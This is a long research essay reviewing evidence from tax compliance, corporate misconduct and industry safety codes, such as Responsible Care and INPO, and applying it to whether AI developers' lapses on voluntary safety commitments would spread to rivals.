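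In February 2002, a local tax commissioner in Switzerland sent some residents a letter appealing to their sense of duty. *Moral Suasion* (2004) compared the recipients with a control group on whether they filed and paid on time and whether they honestly declared items such as capital gains and lottery winnings. The letter had hardly any effect.

The British letters may have worked better because the tax office already knew about the debts, so recipients couldn't hide them and only had to decide when to pay. In Minnesota, people were deciding how much income to report, including income the state might never find out about. Most of them had also done nothing wrong, so there was less misreporting for the letters to correct.

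The closest AI parallel to a late tax bill is a missed deadline, such as the one for the safety frameworks promised in Seoul. In December 2025, ten signatories had published their frameworks and six were still late. The British tax experiments give some reason to think that one or two of the six might have published sooner if the British or Korean government had written to tell them that the other ten already had. The Minnesota results give much less reason to think that such a letter would make a company test its models more honestly in private.

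These letters all told people that others were behaving well, whereas contagion starts when people learn that others are behaving badly. Tax offices are understandably reluctant to test the effect of telling taxpayers that cheating is common. If taxpayers resemble the students in the charity experiment, who copied bad examples but not good ones, the weak response to these letters could understate the harm done when taxpayers learn that others cheat.

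Coleman's explanation suggests that the effect depends on what people believed beforehand. Learning that a tenth of taxpayers cheat would reassure someone who thought a third did, but shock someone who thought nobody did. AI executives hire one another's staff and follow one another's launches closely, so they probably know roughly how their rivals behave. A newspaper report about a skipped test would then surprise the public more than it would surprise the executives.

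### Appeals to norms compared with warnings about enforcement

*Nudging for Tax Compliance* (Antinyan and Asatryan, 2025) combines about a thousand estimates from such trials, covering up to 71 interventions. All were nudges, which try to change behavior without changing the tax rules or penalties. The table applies the paper's average results to 1,000 taxpayers, about a quarter of whom would have complied without a letter.

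| Letter | Increase over no letter | Number who comply |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | About 250 |
| Simple reminder | 2.7 points | About 277 |
| Appeal to tax morale | 4.1 points | About 291 |
| Warning about enforcement | 5.9 points | About 309 |

Beyond the effect of a simple reminder, appeals to tax morale added 1.4 points, while warnings about enforcement, such as the chance of an audit or the size of a fine, added 3.2 points. Tax morale covers reasons for paying other than money and fear, including a sense of duty, gratitude for public services and the example of others, so the 1.4-point figure isn't an estimate for norm messages alone.

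Even the smaller of these effects is uncertain. An earlier version of the analysis, covering just over 40 trials, found that appeals to tax morale were ineffective on average. Antinyan and Asatryan also found signs of selective reporting, which could make nudges look more effective than they are if trials that found no effect were less likely to be published. They add that nudges are especially promising for late taxpayers, which fits the contrast between Britain and Minnesota.

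The reminder alone had a larger effect than adding the appeal to tax morale, presumably because many people forget to pay. An AI developer with a legal department is unlikely to have forgotten that it promised the British government a safety framework. The part of the effect that applies best to AI developers is therefore the small increase of 1.4 or 3.2 points from the appeal.

A warning also has to be believable. In the compliance condition from the models, a warning works by raising q, the estimated chance of a sanction, or S, the expected loss from it. California's attorney general could send OpenAI a credible warning because the state has a law to enforce. Officials have nothing similar to threaten under the White House accord.

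Warnings can also backfire. In another part of the Minnesota project, the state told a random sample of taxpayers that it would definitely examine their next returns closely. *The Determinants of Income Tax Compliance* (Blumenthal, Christian and Slemrod, 1998) found that people whose sources of income gave them more opportunity to cheat responded much more strongly. But people with high incomes reported much less income than similar people who had received no warning.

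The researchers suggest that well-off taxpayers see an audit as a negotiation, which gives them a reason to start with a low figure. AI developers are more like these taxpayers than like people who forgot a deadline, because they have expert advisers and rules that leave room for argument. If Larkspur knows that an auditor is coming, it might test its models more carefully, or it might ask its lawyers for the narrowest defensible reading of its framework.

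### How tax avoidance resembles a weakened safety framework

Companies resemble AI developers more than individual taxpayers do, because they answer to shareholders and watch their competitors. However, most research on how companies influence one another's taxes is about avoidance, which is usually legal. Judd (2024) describes avoidance as a continuum from strategies that fully comply with the law to aggressive interpretations of its ambiguities.

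In tax law, "evasion" means breaking the law, for example by hiding income, so its counterpart in AI safety is a breach. For AI developers, "evasion" means defending a disputed reading of a safety commitment, and the tax counterpart is aggressive avoidance. OpenAI's narrow reading of its framework for GPT-5.3-Codex resembles this kind of avoidance.

Legal tax avoidance can also resemble an AI developer's revision of its safety framework. A company that openly moves a subsidiary to a country with lower taxes does so legally, but its rivals still face a competitor with lower costs. The parallel isn't perfect, because a company can only lobby for a different tax law, while an AI developer can rewrite its own framework.

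Data on tax avoidance are most useful for judging whether loose readings and open revisions of safety commitments spread. They provide little evidence about whether a plain breach would spread, because a company that copies a rival's legal tax scheme hasn't had to overcome any reluctance to break the law.

Researchers usually measure tax avoidance with the effective tax rate, which is a company's tax divided by its profit before tax. A company that pays $200 million on a profit of $1 billion has a rate of 20%. A low rate can be a sign of avoidance, but it can also come from a tax credit used as lawmakers intended.

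### Following competitors or facing the same conditions

Companies in the same industry often change their tax rates at the same time, but that alone doesn't mean they copy one another. The changes may have a common cause, such as a new tax break they all use or a drop in audits they have all noticed.

Bird, Edwards and Ruchti used changes of executive to study whether companies react to each other's tax rates. Some executives seem to bring a particular attitude to tax with them. If companies' tax rates tend to fall when a certain finance chief arrives, the researchers can estimate how much of the change is due to that person. Suppose this finance chief joins a company called Larkspur, and its tax rate drops. The appointment shouldn't directly affect the taxes of another company, Dunmore, so if Dunmore's rate then drops too, Dunmore is probably reacting to Larkspur.

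Companies followed their peers, but only slightly. When changes of executive shifted the average tax rate of a company's peers, the company's own rate moved in the same direction by about a tenth as much. If the peers' average fell by five percentage points, the company's rate would fall by about half a point.

The method works only if the timing of the appointments is unrelated to industry conditions. If several companies hired aggressive finance chiefs because they all faced the same pressure on profits, some of the apparent copying would still be due to that pressure.

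Bird and colleagues also found that companies changed the tax rates they reported in their accounts but not the rates they paid in cash. The two can differ because accounting rules let a company recognise a tax cost in one year and pay it in another. Investors watch reported earnings closely, so companies seem to have matched their peers where investors would notice.

AI developers might respond to one another in the same way. If Larkspur published thinner safety reports, Dunmore might cut its own reports to match while continuing to run the same tests. To outsiders, this would look like a fall in safety standards, even though only disclosure had fallen. Dunmore might instead keep publishing an impressive report while doing less of the work behind it. Anyone studying contagion from published documents alone would have trouble identifying either case.

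Companies also follow their competitors towards paying more tax. When outside events have pushed some companies in an industry to do more or less tax planning, others in the industry have moved the same way. One reason seems to be that they don't want to look more aggressive than their competitors, and there is some evidence that they learn methods from one another. Unlike the students who copied only bad examples, companies copy good ones too, which suggests that a developer that tightened its safety rules might also have followers.

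Loretz and Moore (2009) found that companies benchmark themselves against others in the same country and the same industry. They explain this by reputation, arguing that the public and other stakeholders judge a company's tax payments against those of its peers. The pattern was stronger among companies whose average effective rate was above the official tax rate, a little like the charity experiment, in which the students who had behaved best at first changed the most. But their evidence comes from statistical links between companies' tax rates, so it separates copying from shared conditions less convincingly than evidence from a change of executive does.

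Company boards may encourage this conformity. A second article from the Wisconsin School of Business reports that chief executives were more likely to lose their jobs if their companies paid tax at an unusually low or high rate. After the dismissal, the company's rate tended to move back towards those of its peers. An AI executive whose company takes far longer over safety tests than its rivals might also risk dismissal, even if the tests were all worthwhile. If so, a breach by one rival would matter less than a gradual decline in compliance among most of them, because the board compares the company with the whole group.

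### Whether the biggest companies set the example

Companies might pay special attention to the leaders in their market. In *Product Market Power and Tax Avoidance* (Wisconsin School of Business, 2014), Dan Lynch summarises his research with Thomas Kubick, Michael Mayberry and Thomas Omer on companies' financial statements from 1993 to 2010. A company has product market power if it has more influence than its competitors over the price, quality and nature of the products in its market. Companies with more of this power avoided more tax. Lynch and his colleagues think these companies could take the risk because a failed tax scheme was less likely to threaten their position.

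Other companies mainly moved towards their industry's average level of tax avoidance. When the researchers controlled for this, they found that companies also moved towards the leaders' level.

Adjusting for the industry average helps rule out conditions that affect every company alike, such as a cut in the tax rate. It doesn't rule out the possibility that leaders act first and their rivals later do the same thing independently. A market leader with a large tax department might spot a loophole, and its smaller rivals might appear to follow it when they find the same loophole a year later without looking at the leader's accounts.

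Other results make it doubtful that influence runs only from leaders to followers. Loretz and Moore found that the largest companies responded to their peers more strongly than smaller ones did. When outside events changed competitors' tax planning, there was no consistent evidence that followers imitated leaders. Companies seem to influence one another, but the evidence that leaders have a special influence is weak.

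Companies have a commercial reason to care about their rivals' taxes. In *Corporate tax avoidance and industry concentration*, Martin, Parenti and Toubal studied American companies since the mid-1990s and found by three methods that avoiding tax increased a company's sales. A company with a smaller tax bill can presumably cut its prices or invest more. This is real-world evidence that one company's rule-bending can raise g, a rival's gain from doing the same.

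Some apparent copying may be coordination. Chaim (2023) argues that companies with the same large shareholders can all become more aggressive at once and overload the tax office with complicated cases, making each company less likely to get caught because the office runs out of auditors. The argument is theoretical, but it complicates the idea that a regulator could easily watch six AI developers at once. Six investigations would be much harder to manage if each involved months of argument over what a framework means than if each took a week.

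The response found by Bird and colleagues is small, which suggests that loose practice would not spread far by imitation alone. Suppose one of six companies lowers its tax rate by 10 points. For each of the other five, the average rate among its peers falls by 2 points, and the company lowers its own rate by 10% of that, or 0.2 points. The five companies' reactions to one another's changes then lower each rate by only about another 0.02 points.

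AI developers could behave differently from companies paying tax, because many of their decisions are all-or-nothing. A company can cut its tax rate by a fifth of a point, but a developer must either release a model or hold it back. If a developer is already close to dropping a rule, a small influence from other developers could be enough to make it do so, as in the threshold model. For rules that developers can weaken by degrees, such as how many hours outside experts spend attacking a model, the tax data suggest that most of a shared decline would have causes other than copying.

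The leading AI developers also differ from the market leaders in the tax data, who avoided more tax than everyone else. The biggest developers could show better compliance with the 2023 White House commitments than smaller ones. A small developer that copied OpenAI's or Google's whole record might therefore improve its own practices. It would do worse if it copied only their lapses, which a company short of staff and money could find much easier.

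## Evidence from corporate misconduct

Misreporting profits, cheating clients and certifying cars that exceed emissions limits all break rules, whereas legal tax avoidance does not. Studies of these offences therefore come closer to showing whether a clear breach of a safety commitment would spread.

### Why similar conduct doesn't prove influence

Misconduct often clusters within an industry, city or office. The economist Charles Manski distinguished three possible explanations. Misconduct may spread from one offender to another (contagion), offenders may be responding to the same conditions, or similar people may have ended up together, as when dishonest financial advisers choose employers that tolerate dishonesty.

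Even where influence exists, it is hard to measure. If Larkspur and Dunmore both loosen their testing in the same year, each may be reacting to the other, and comparing them won't show which company influenced the other. Manski called this the reflection problem, because a person and their mirror image also move together.

Researchers have tried to get around these problems in several ways. Some check whether one company's misconduct began only after news of another's came out. Others study people who got new colleagues for reasons unrelated to their own conduct. Still others follow the same person from one employer to the next, so that the person's fixed traits can't explain a change in conduct.

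### Manipulated profits after a peer's announcement

A company that finds errors in its published accounts has to publish a correction, called a restatement. *Evidence on Contagion in Earnings Management* (Kedia, Koh and Rajgopal, 2015) studied 2,376 restatements announced in the United States between 1997 and 2008, leaving out those that revised profits upwards.

Companies announced restatements an average of 2.6 years after they began misreporting. Kedia and colleagues used this gap to separate contagion from shared pressure. If a company starts misreporting while a peer's misreporting is still secret, the two probably face the same pressures or have private contacts. If it starts after the peer's announcement, it may have learned from the news. The researchers therefore estimated how a company's chance of starting to misreport depended on the share of its industry that had announced a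 restatement in the past year. They controlled for the share that had begun misreporting but not yet admitted it, and for the company's debts, size and stock returns.

In 1997–99, a company was 15% more likely to start misreporting if 2.7% of the companies in its industry had restated their financial results in the past year than if none had. In 2000–02, it was 11% more likely. Only about 24 companies in a thousand started misreporting in an average year, so the increase amounts to roughly three more per thousand.

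Companies also tended to manipulate the same part of their accounts, such as revenue, that a peer had just corrected in its own. In the years up to 2002, misreporting also spread within metropolitan areas, among companies that mostly belonged to different industries and faced different pressures. Kedia and colleagues think these neighbours learned that getting caught had only minor consequences. In the compliance condition, this would lower q, the estimated chance of a sanction, or S, the loss a sanction would bring.

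The data include only companies that eventually corrected their accounts. If auditors looked harder at an industry after its first restatement, they would have found more misreporting there even if no company had copied another. Some restatements also correct honest mistakes.

### Whether punishment stopped the spread

Kedia and colleagues conclude that misreporting did not spread when the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, took action against the restating company or when its shareholders sued. Their estimates don't support such a firm conclusion. If they did, this would be the best real-world evidence that punishing Larkspur keeps Dunmore compliant.

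The table shows how strongly restatements predicted new misreporting in the same industry, with zero meaning no relationship. The p-value is the chance of getting an estimate at least that far from zero if there were no relationship. Researchers usually look for a p-value below 0.05.

| Years | Restatements without SEC action | Restatements with SEC action |
|---|---|---|
| 1997–99 | 12.7 (p = 0.01) | 29.5 (p = 0.33) |
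| 2000–02 | 5.4 (p < 0.01) | 4.3 (p = 0.20) |
| 2003–05 | 1.9 (p = 0.40) | 7.8 (p = 0.25) |
| 2006–08 | 2.4 (p = 0.08) | 7.8 (p = 0.18) |

None of the estimates in the right-hand column is statistically significant, which is why the researchers see no contagion there. But three of the four are larger than the estimates beside them. The SEC acted against only 291 of the 2,376 companies, so the right-hand estimates are imprecise and compatible with both no spread and a great deal of it. Kedia and colleagues report no test of whether the two columns differ. The results for lawsuits are similar.

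So misreporting did seem to spread after restatements that went unpunished, but the study leaves open whether punishment would have stopped it.

The same problem affects their claim about the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which made chief executives certify their companies' accounts and led to stricter audits. The researchers think the law stopped misreporting from spreading in 2003–05, and that the spread resumed once the fear wore off. But the overall estimates for 2003–05 and 2006–08 are nearly identical (2.7 and 3.1), although only the later one is statistically significant. Even in 2003–05, there was a statistically significant rise in misreporting after restatements by large companies and after those announced in a press release.

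Some of the misconduct may also have changed form. *Audit Committee Interlocks and the Contagion of Accrual-Based and Real Earnings Management* (Dharwadkar, Zhou and colleagues, 2016) cites earlier evidence that within three years of the Act, companies had switched from manipulating their accounts to manipulating the business itself. A company can, for example, cut its research budget to raise this year's profit. That doesn't make the accounts wrong, so it wouldn't lead to a restatement. Similarly, an AI developer that no longer dared to skip a test might run a weaker one.

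Company size and the severity of the case also seemed to matter. Restatements by companies larger than their industry's median predicted new misreporting in all four periods, while those by smaller companies did not. The gap was especially wide after 2002. This gives some support to the idea that a breach by OpenAI or Google would influence more developers than one by a start-up.

The most severe quarter of restatements had no significant effect in any period, and from 2000 onwards the estimates were negative. Kedia and colleagues suggest that managers see extreme cases as something they would never do. Ajzenman found the opposite pattern in Mexico, where only the most serious corruption cases had a significant effect on cheating in schools. Perhaps the students drew a general lesson about whether honesty is rewarded, while the managers were looking for practices they could get away with.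 If AI executives think like the managers, small and deniable departures from safety frameworks could spread more easily than flagrant ones.

### New co-workers

After regulators expelled the American brokerage Stratton Oakmont from the industry, many of its advisers found jobs elsewhere, and some of their new colleagues soon began committing similar frauds. This one case doesn't show that the advisers caused those frauds, because their new employers may already have been lax.

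*Is Fraud Contagious?* (Dimmock, Gerken and Graham, 2018) uses mergers between advice firms to deal with that problem. Suppose a firm with clean branches in Atlanta and Boston merges with a firm whose Atlanta advisers have a history of misconduct and whose Boston advisers don't. The branches in each city combine, so the first firm's Atlanta advisers now work beside people with bad records, while its Boston advisers don't. Both groups had the same employer and went through the same merger, so any reason the firms had for merging affects them equally.

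Financial advisers whose firms merged were 37% more likely to commit misconduct if the colleagues they met through the merger had a history of it. Dimmock, Gerken and Graham counted the new colleagues' misconduct before the merger and the advisers' own misconduct after it, which avoids the reflection problem, the difficulty of telling who influenced whom. Their 2015 working paper, *Is Fraud Contagious?*, covers 483 mergers and reports that 1.8% of advisers committed fraud in the three years after a merger. At that rate, a 37% increase would mean about 25 offenders per thousand advisers instead of 18.

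The researchers also ran 5,000 simulations that assigned advisers to random branches, and none produced an effect as large as the real one. Dishonest supervisors did not explain the effect either. It was somewhat stronger between advisers of similar age or the same ethnicity, and when the newcomers came from the larger branch.

This is the strongest causal evidence on misconduct in business. Later work has incorporated the finding. *Misconduct and market implications* (2026) lists co-worker influence among the main causes of misconduct by advisers. It also notes that much of the money advisers manage follows them when they change firms, which gives firms a commercial reason to hire advisers with poor records.

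But the study measures influence among people who share an office, and advisers who cheat clients usually do so for their own gain. Executives decide for the whole company whether to release an untested AI model.

### New employers

Car emissions inspectors can pass a car that pollutes too much to please a customer, and some garages are much more lenient than others. *Ethical Spillovers in Firms* (Pierce and Snyder, 2008) followed 1,104 inspectors who worked for more than one garage in a northern US state in 2003 and 2004. It estimated each garage's leniency from tests by its other inspectors, adjusting for the age, model and mileage of the cars.

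When inspectors changed garages, their own pass rates moved towards the new garage's by about 18% of the difference between the two garages. If the new garage passed 10 percentage points more cars than the old one, the inspector's pass rate rose by about 1.8 points. The shift was about 12% of the difference at small garages and 40% at large ones.

The change came almost at once, so Pierce and Snyder doubt that inspectors' views on cheating had gradually changed. They can't tell whether pay, instructions or colleagues made the difference. They also acknowledge that inspectors chose their new jobs, which makes this weaker causal evidence than the mergers. Competition is also a shared cause of leniency among garages. Using 28 million tests from more than 11,000 garages, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues found that inspections were more lenient where garages faced more competition.

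In the adviser studies, existing staff changed when people with bad records joined them, whereas in the inspector studies, the newcomers adapted to their new workplace. Hiring from Larkspur can spread its rule-breaking to Dunmore only if the new hires change how Dunmore's staff behave. One engineer who joins a company of several thousand will probably adapt to it, but a whole team hired from Larkspur might bring its habits along.

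AI researchers often move between rivals, so this channel exists, but it can also spread good practice. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling future AI systems, joined Anthropic in 2024 after publicly criticising OpenAI's safety priorities. *Ethical fit, diversity, and attrition* finds that how long emissions inspectors stay with an employer depends strongly on how well their standards match the employer's. If a breach drives careful staff from Larkspur to Dunmore, Larkspur may become laxer and Dunmore stricter.

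That would be the reverse of contagion, if the newcomers have some influence. The merger study's researchers warn in the American Association for Physician Leadership's *Team Building and Teamwork* that honest employees rarely improve dishonest ones and bad behavior seems easier to learn than good.

### Shared directors

Companies can also learn about each other's practices privately, through shared directors. In *Board Interlocks and Earnings Management Contagion*, Chiu, Teoh and Tian (2010) found that sharing a director with a company that was manipulating its profits roughly doubled the odds that a company was doing the same. Sharing one with a company that wasn't doing so lowered the odds. Good examples therefore seemed to spread too, unlike in the charity experiment.

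The link was stronger when the shared director chaired the board or sat on the audit committee, which oversees the accounts. The published version, *Board interlocks and earnings management contagion*, reports that the link was also stronger for irregularities than for errors, as one would expect if directors were passing on deliberate practices.

A lax director might simply allow manipulation on every board he or she joins. Chiu and colleagues tested this by looking at directors who had joined a company after serving at one that manipulated its accounts, and found no stronger effect in those cases. But the link weakens when they account for similar directors ending up on connected boards. Mandatory retirement ages offer a cleaner test, since a director who has to leave at 72 isn't leaving because of the accounts.

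Shared directors are probably a narrow channel in AI, since American antitrust law generally stops one person from sitting on the boards of two competitors. Developers can still share investors, law firms and outside evaluators. Kedia and colleagues mention that misreporting could also spread privately through a lax auditor with several clients. If Larkspur and Dunmore hired the same outside auditor to meet the White House accord, and the auditor accepted a lenient reading of the rules at Larkspur, that reading could soon become normal at Dunmore.

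### Cities with more misconduct

Most of the leading American AI developers have their headquarters in or near San Francisco, so local attitudes could affect several of them at once. *The Geography of Financial Misconduct* (Parsons, Sulaeman and Titman, 2018) compared public companies in 20 large American cities over four decades and found that financial misconduct was up to three times as common in some cities as in others. In an earlier draft, the average share of companies engaged in misconduct in a given year ranged from 0.48% in Indianapolis to 1.66% in Miami, according to Reuter's *Discussion of "The Geography of Financial Misconduct"* (2015).

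Cities with more financial misconduct also had more political corruption, marital infidelity and other misbehavior. The correlation between a city's misconduct rate and its ranking on these other behaviors was 0.60. Differences in enforcement and company type did not explain the pattern, and the researchers attribute much of it to local norms.

Parsons and colleagues don't know where those norms come from. In the 2014 version of the paper, they wrote that peers appeared to cause companies' misconduct. In the published version, they write more cautiously that the norms could come from peers, local institutions such as churches, or the kinds of people who live in each city. Chiu and colleagues found no significant spread between neighbouring companies once they took shared directors into account. Similar attitudes among developers in San Francisco would therefore be weak evidence that one developer's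 breach had influenced another.

### Watching a competitor from outside

AI developers don't need shared staff or directors to learn about each other, because they can read each other's safety frameworks and system cards. Kedia and colleagues provide the best evidence that public news alone can spread misconduct. The stronger response they found to press releases suggests that publicity contributes to the spread.

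A competitor's success can also put pressure on other companies, even if it reveals no misconduct. *Earnings Management* (Bratten, Payne and Thomas, 2016) found that when an industry leader reported good news, other companies made more use of accounting judgements that raise reported profits, and were more likely to meet expectations. The researchers think managers expected investors to compare their companies with the leader. Similarly, an impressive launch by Larkspur could push Dunmore to rush its own tests, even if Larkspur had tested its model thoroughly.

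### When a scandal hurts innocent competitors

A scandal can also give other companies a reason to be careful. In 2015, regulators revealed that Volkswagen had cheated on emissions tests. *Firms and Collective Reputation* (2019) estimates that the scandal reduced US sales of BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Smart by about 105,000 cars, worth $5.2 billion. Some buyers switched from Volkswagen to these brands, but the damage to the reputation of German cars outweighed that gain.

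Lenders react in a similar way. *Swimming upstream* (Parsons, Sulaeman and Titman, 2015) found that after a wave of financial misconduct in a region, credit became harder to get and more expensive even for local companies that nobody had accused.

These losses are a reason to take more care, but they don't show that anyone did. They also make it less likely that Dunmore would win customers by keeping a promise that Larkspur had broken. If the public blamed all AI developers, Dunmore would lose business even if it kept its promise, so it would have good reason to press Larkspur to comply.

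Investors seem better at telling companies apart. When a company came under investigation for backdating stock options (giving executives options dated to a day when the share price was lower), the shares of companies that shared its directors also fell, but *Director Reputation and Board Oversight* reports smaller falls at those with stronger governance. Chen and Goh, in *Contagion effect of restatements through common directorships*, found that after a company restated its accounts, share prices fell further at companies that shared its directors if their own financial reporting was poor. A developer that could prove it had kept its safety commitments might therefore suffer less from a rival's scandal, which would give it a reason to keep them.

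## Evidence from voluntary industry safety codes

One company's disaster can also push its whole industry to make safety promises. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the public blamed other chemical companies too. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with an unfavorable view of the industry rose from 40% to 58%. In 1989 the industry's main American trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, responded with Responsible Care, a safety and environmental code that every member had to adopt.

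### What Responsible Care required

*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox) describes the code's ten guiding principles and more than 100 management practices. These identified areas for companies to work on but didn't set targets. A member had to keep reducing its waste, for example, but the code didn't specify by how much, so a company could comply by phasing out a dangerous solvent or by using less paper in its offices. OpenAI's promise to "sufficiently minimize" a risk gives the company similar discretion over how much to do.

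Members assessed their own progress each year, and their chief executives signed the results. The Council's policy was to remove companies that persistently ignored the code. One of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the Council had never expelled a company for ignoring the code.

The code also required members to make their safety and environmental policies public. In 1992 a campaign organisation, the Public Interest Research Group, phoned 192 members' facilities with nine questions about those policies, and only 58% responded. When it repeated the survey in 1998, only 25% could and would provide the required information, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014).

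### Whether members polluted less

King and Lenox compared members with the rest of the industry, using the emissions that American factories must report to the government. Their data cover 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted emissions by toxicity and predicted each plant's emissions from its size and line of business. The gap between actual and predicted emissions showed whether a plant was dirtier than others of its kind.

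Members were larger and better known than non-members, but they also polluted more for their size and line of business. Economists call this adverse selection, in which a scheme attracts the participants its organizers least want. A company with a poor record gains most from membership, because after an accident it can tell a court that it followed accepted practice.

Members then cleaned up more slowly than non-members. The difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for each company's fixed characteristics, but that test relied only on the few companies that joined or left during the period. Neither test showed any benefit from joining.

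The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions still fell by nearly half. Improvement sped up after 1990, but only among non-members, perhaps because the code drew critics' attention to companies that hadn't signed it. Lenox credited the progress mainly to public pressure and greater efficiency, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

Comparing members with non-members can't show whether joining made companies pollute more or whether companies that found pollution hard to reduce were more likely to join. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to separate these explanations with data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. Their method relies on companies joining as a whole rather than plant by plant. For example, if local politicians press Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, Dow has more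 reason to join, because it has to do some of the required work anyway. That pressure shouldn't directly affect Dow's plant in Louisiana, so if pollution there changes, membership is the likely reason.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found that membership in Responsible Care, the chemical industry's safety code, raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with an equivalent plant outside the program. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase offset roughly four years of progress. The size of the effect is uncertain, however. *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an earlier draft of the study, used fewer plants and found no average change in pollution per worker, with increases of 7–9% in air pollution in only some of the calculations. The method also fails if what a company learns at one plant helps it reduce pollution at another.

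The code seems to have done better on accidents. Li and colleagues cite research that found fewer accidents at members' plants between 1988 and 2001, although the estimated reduction ranged from less than one to about three accidents a year per 100 plants, depending on the method. They found no such advantage from 1995 to 2010, either because the code helped only in its early years or because other companies had caught up. They suggest that companies want to prevent accidents anyway. An explosion destroys the company's own plant, whereas most of the harm from routine pollution falls on other people. An AI developer likewise has its own reasons to prevent theft of its model weights.

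### Free-riding without evidence of contagion

These studies show that some companies free-rode, enjoying the reputation the code gave them without doing the work. None of the studies tested whether a member did less after seeing another member do less, so they don't show contagion. Free-riding can occur without a bad example, because skipping the work saves money whatever other members do.

Members of Responsible Care also had little chance to copy one another's failures to follow the code. Until 1996, only a consultant knew how far each company had got in implementing it, as Nash explains in *Industry Codes of Practice*. Members could look up one another's emissions in the government's data, but nobody has shown that they relaxed their own efforts as a result.

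King and Lenox found little sign that the membership became dirtier over time, as it should have if bad examples had driven the better companies away. Companies that joined or left after 1990 resembled the existing members, and the cleaner ones were not leaving to escape the others' reputation.

Large companies that depended heavily on chemicals, such as Dow and DuPont, seem to have kept the program going despite free-riding by others. Lenox (2003), in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, argues that they stayed because so much of the industry's reputation was effectively their own. In the threshold model, these companies would have high thresholds, so a few breaches by smaller firms wouldn't make them leave. But Lenox thinks the program would probably have collapsed if they had left.

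### Codes that expelled members

Lenox and Nash (2003) examined whether the threat of expulsion changes who joins a code. They compared four trade association codes, using data on more than 4,000 American companies in the chemical, textile and paper industries. At least one code attracted dirtier companies, while another attracted cleaner ones. By Lenox's account, the codes that avoided attracting dirtier companies had a history of expelling members who didn't comply, and the less successful codes had none. With only four codes, other differences between them could also explain the result, and Lenox and Nash offer expulsion only as a likely explanation.

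The National Association of Chemical Distributors shows how an industry group can enforce its code by suspending or expelling members. In 1992 it suspended several companies for missing the deadline for their first self-assessments, and all of them later complied and rejoined. It ended three memberships in 1995 because the companies refused to send their policies to an outside reviewer, and nine more after it began requiring on-site audits in 1998.

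Nash traces this strictness to the distributors' suppliers. Responsible Care required chemical manufacturers to check that distributors handled their products safely, and several manufacturers had stopped using distributors that didn't. A distributor could therefore lose business if it couldn't show that it was careful. S was large in the compliance condition even though the distributors' association never fined anyone. The manufacturers' own association faced no such demand from suppliers, and it depended on fees from the companies it would have had to expel.

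### What changed with outside certification

In 2002 the Council decided to make independent certification compulsory. Members had to start obtaining it in 2005, complete the first round by the end of 2007 and renew it every three years. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business), King lists impartial checks among the features of effective codes and says his research with Lenox helped Responsible Care achieve its promise.

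Later studies found no clear benefit from third-party certification. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members' plants with others before and after certification began, using 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, and found no discernible average effect on emissions. An earlier version had found that members' pollution fell after certification began, but the published version doesn't support that conclusion. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) made a similar comparison for 1,136 facilities and found no significant effect on accidents.

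Certification may still have had some effect. Members knew by 2002 that it was coming, so some may have improved early, which would make the change in 2005 look smaller. But the certifiers checked management practices, so a plant could have a well-documented plan for reducing pollution, pass its audit and go on polluting as before. An audit of an AI developer could fail in the same way if the auditor confirmed that the company had a procedure for testing models without checking whether the tests would catch a dangerous one.

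### The nuclear industry after Three Mile Island

American nuclear companies built a much stricter system. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and by the end of the year the industry had set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about INPO *Hostages of Each Other* because another serious accident at any plant could have turned the public against every nuclear company.

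INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years. The teams include staff from other nuclear companies, who watch operators at work and read their procedures. INPO then grades the plant from 1 (the best) to 5 and reveals the grades at an annual meeting of the companies' chief executives. An executive whose plant has done badly faces embarrassment in front of peers who know that the plant endangers their own businesses. A company with a poor grade also pays more to the industry's mutual insurer.

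The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can close a plant, backs up INPO. Rees called the commission the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". According to King and Lenox, INPO twice showed the commission INPO's assessment of a plant, and in one of those cases the commission inspected the plant and ordered it to shut down.

Peer pressure was not always enough. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. The regulator closed it in 1987 after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's inspections also missed serious corrosion at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers discovered in 2002 that acid had eaten most of the way through the reactor's steel lid.

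Rees judged INPO highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents, and American plants did become more reliable. It is harder to tell how much INPO contributed, because the regulator also became stricter after 1979 and every American nuclear operator joined INPO. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out that when nearly a whole industry adopts a code at once, researchers have no non-members to compare with members. The case for INPO therefore rests on a detailed history, which is weaker evidence of cause and effect than the studies of Responsible Care, whose findings were less favorable.

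In 2011 the national commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill recommended a similar institute for offshore drilling. It warned that oil companies might resist because they didn't want competitors to learn their commercial secrets. Nuclear companies mostly sold electricity in separate regions at regulated prices, so they had less to lose by letting one another's engineers in.

### When pledges lead to improvement

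Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Some had promised to police themselves under a government policy that reduced penalties for companies that found, reported and corrected their own violations. Short and Toffel examined which of these facilities went on to comply better.

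Facilities were more likely to keep their promises if regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and less likely if they had promised under an explicit threat of sanctions or had a poor compliance record. A threat can persuade a reluctant company to sign a promise without making it want to keep it, so the finding about threats does not necessarily contradict the argument for strict enforcement. Regular inspection, unlike the initial threat, continues after the company has signed.

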